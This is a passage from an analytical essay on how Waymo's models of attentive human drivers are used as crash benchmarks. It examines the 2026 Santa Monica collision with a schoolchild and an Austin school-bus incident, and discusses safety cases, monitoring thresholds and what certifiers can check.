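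The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car crossed the line at a medium angle, most people in the simulator hit it, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. In the turning situation, a version that replanned constantly, without waiting for surprise to build up, avoided all the collisions that the full model often had. This version drove better but matched human behaviour less closely. Scientists want an accurate model of human limits, but using one as a benchmark means excusing an automated car for collisions that people typically have.

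Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Referees judge whether the research is sound, but their approval doesn't mean that a regulator has accepted the model as a standard or that an outsider has repeated the calculation for a particular crash. The preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that four of the authors worked for Waymo and that Delft University of Technology received Waymo funding for part of the research. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so critics can now test the newer model themselves.

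### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five vehicles queueing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the taxi had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. These preliminary findings are from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

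Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its "peer-reviewed model" put the impact speed of a fully attentive human driver at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model or give its inputs or the calculation. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) attributes the 14 mph figure to the model that preceded ReD.

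Braking at a constant rate a over a distance d reduces the square of the speed by 2ad. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled human needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The comparison therefore depends on the taxi starting to brake roughly a quarter of a second earlier, the time a car at 17 mph takes to cover the 2-metre difference.

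The difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the modelled driver braking about a quarter of a second later. A computer may well react that much faster than a person. But lowering the intercept of the response-time line by the same amount would remove the difference, and attentive people's response times can easily vary by that much. Without the model's inputs, nobody outside Waymo can tell how reliable the 14 mph figure is.

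A more serious objection is that a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The agency will also examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it obeys speed limits. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* takes this to mean that 17 mph may have been too fast regardless of the posted limit.

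Waymo's own figures support the objection. Braking that reduces the square of the speed by 253 will stop any car travelling at less than √253, or 15.9 mph, so from 15 mph the taxi would have stopped before it reached the girl. Under the same assumptions, the modelled human driver would have stopped from about 14 mph if they needed one second to respond. These calculations put the girl at the same distance ahead of the car in each case, but she was moving, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

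Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the taxi was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments earlier. The published facts do not establish this. With a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 metres per second squared, a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph before it had to brake. The car's speed log would be enough to determine whether it broke the limit.

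Waymo could reply that the taxi was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and that the comparison was never meant to cover the taxi's approach. *Collision Avoidance Testing* describes a test of how a car responds once someone else has created a conflict, and Waymo combines it with other tests before approving its software. The second reply defends the test but weakens Waymo's conclusion, because the modelled human starts with the taxi's speed and position. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about scenario testing in general in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They find that it focuses on avoiding collisions and does not fully measure good driving.

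Waymo says that ReD can also show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. In principle, it could estimate how fast such a driver would have passed the queue. That estimate would depend on how heavily the model weights preferred speed against safety margin, and the published weights come from fitting conflicts between cars. Measuring how fast people drive along that street at 8:30 on a school day would be more direct, although ordinary drivers may not be careful.

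Neither agency's document gives an impact speed or assesses the 14 mph figure. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 9 November 2026) mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reports no outcome.

### An assumption about people in a safety case

The speed at which a vehicle should pass a queue of cars outside a school depends on what its designer assumes about children hidden behind the queue, and that assumption belongs in the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because the designers misjudged a situation or people misused the system in a foreseeable way. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, and calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer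 hold. Neither standard gives a reaction time or an error rate for people.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows the kind of assumption that needs this treatment. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

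A safety case for such a car must include a claim about how reliably people answer its questions. For example, it might claim that assistants wrongly report a bus's signals as off in at most 1 case in 1,000 (an invented figure). By the rule of three, 3,000 test questions without a wrong answer would support that claim. The test should include assistants at the end of a shift and video taken in low sun. Testing only alert people with clear pictures would leave out conditions that make the task harder, as Boeing did when it left out the other alerts.

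The developer also has to state the conditions in which the claim holds, and the car waits in all others. The claim might hold only in daylight, when the side of the bus is in view and the assistant is not dealing with another car.

Monitoring can check the claim directly, because the car records what the assistant saw and a reviewer can grade the answer afterwards. Suppose the fleet asks 1,000 such questions a month. If the claim is true, about one answer a month will be wrong on average, and four or more will be wrong in only about 2% of months. If the true error rate is five times as high, four or more will be wrong in about 73% of months. Four wrong answers in a month is therefore a reasonable alarm threshold, because it gives few false alarms and a good chance of catching a serious problem within two months.

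The safety case needs to specify the response to an alarm before the alarm occurs. For example, the company could stop accepting an assistant's "no" as permission to pass a bus and have every car wait until the bus drives away. Requiring two assistants to agree would help less than it seems, because both would be looking at the same unclear picture.

Counting bad outcomes is a poorer check on an assumption than counting wrong answers. According to The Straits Times, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. The company said it had finished updating the software that November, but most of the known incidents came later, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack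 of citations is encouraging, but it depends on people witnessing and reporting each violation, and it doesn't show whether the car or the assistant was at fault.

The recall changed the cars' software, and in the Austin incident two months after the update, a person gave a wrong answer. The 737 MAX remains the clearest published case of regulators acting on a failed assumption about people.

### What a certifier can check

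A certifier can check much of a human model without a theory of driving. They can rerun the calculation, compare the model's response times with recorded ones, and change each parameter to see when a pass becomes a fail. In the Santa Monica case, the certifier would ask Waymo for the recorded paths, the moment the modelled driver first noticed the girl, and the impact speeds if the driver had responded a quarter of a second faster and a quarter of a second slower.

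A certifier can also test the model by itself, in situations where the human behaviour is known. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports such a test. The driver model came from the research literature and was intended for cars that predict how others will respond to them. The experimenters fitted it to each of 3,279 recorded lane changes, then ran it in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic distances from other cars. The recorded drivers had none of these problems. Fitting the model to each recording separately favoured it, so the result counts strongly against using it in a safety argument.

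The start of the comparison is harder to check. Somebody has to decide when an attentive driver would first have seen that something was wrong, and a tenth of a second matters when a child is between two parked vehicles. Waymo presents ReD as an advance partly because it makes this decision without human annotations or hand-written rules. Automation makes the decision consistent, and a certifier can inspect the code, but the code still reflects the modellers' expectations. Schumann and colleagues chose the traffic norms separately for each situation.

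Deciding whether a new street is similar enough to those in the evidence also takes some judgement. Monitoring after deployment can reveal a mistake in that judgement, but only for behaviour that occurs often enough to be counted.

Data can describe the typical attentive driver, the fastest tenth of drivers, and the parent who slows to walking pace outside a school, but it can't determine which of them should be the reference driver. That choice decides which collisions the public has to accept from a machine. For Regulation No. 157, the choice was made in a public process, with objections on file. When a company sets the intercept itself, a certifier can at least require the company to publish the value and the reasons for it.
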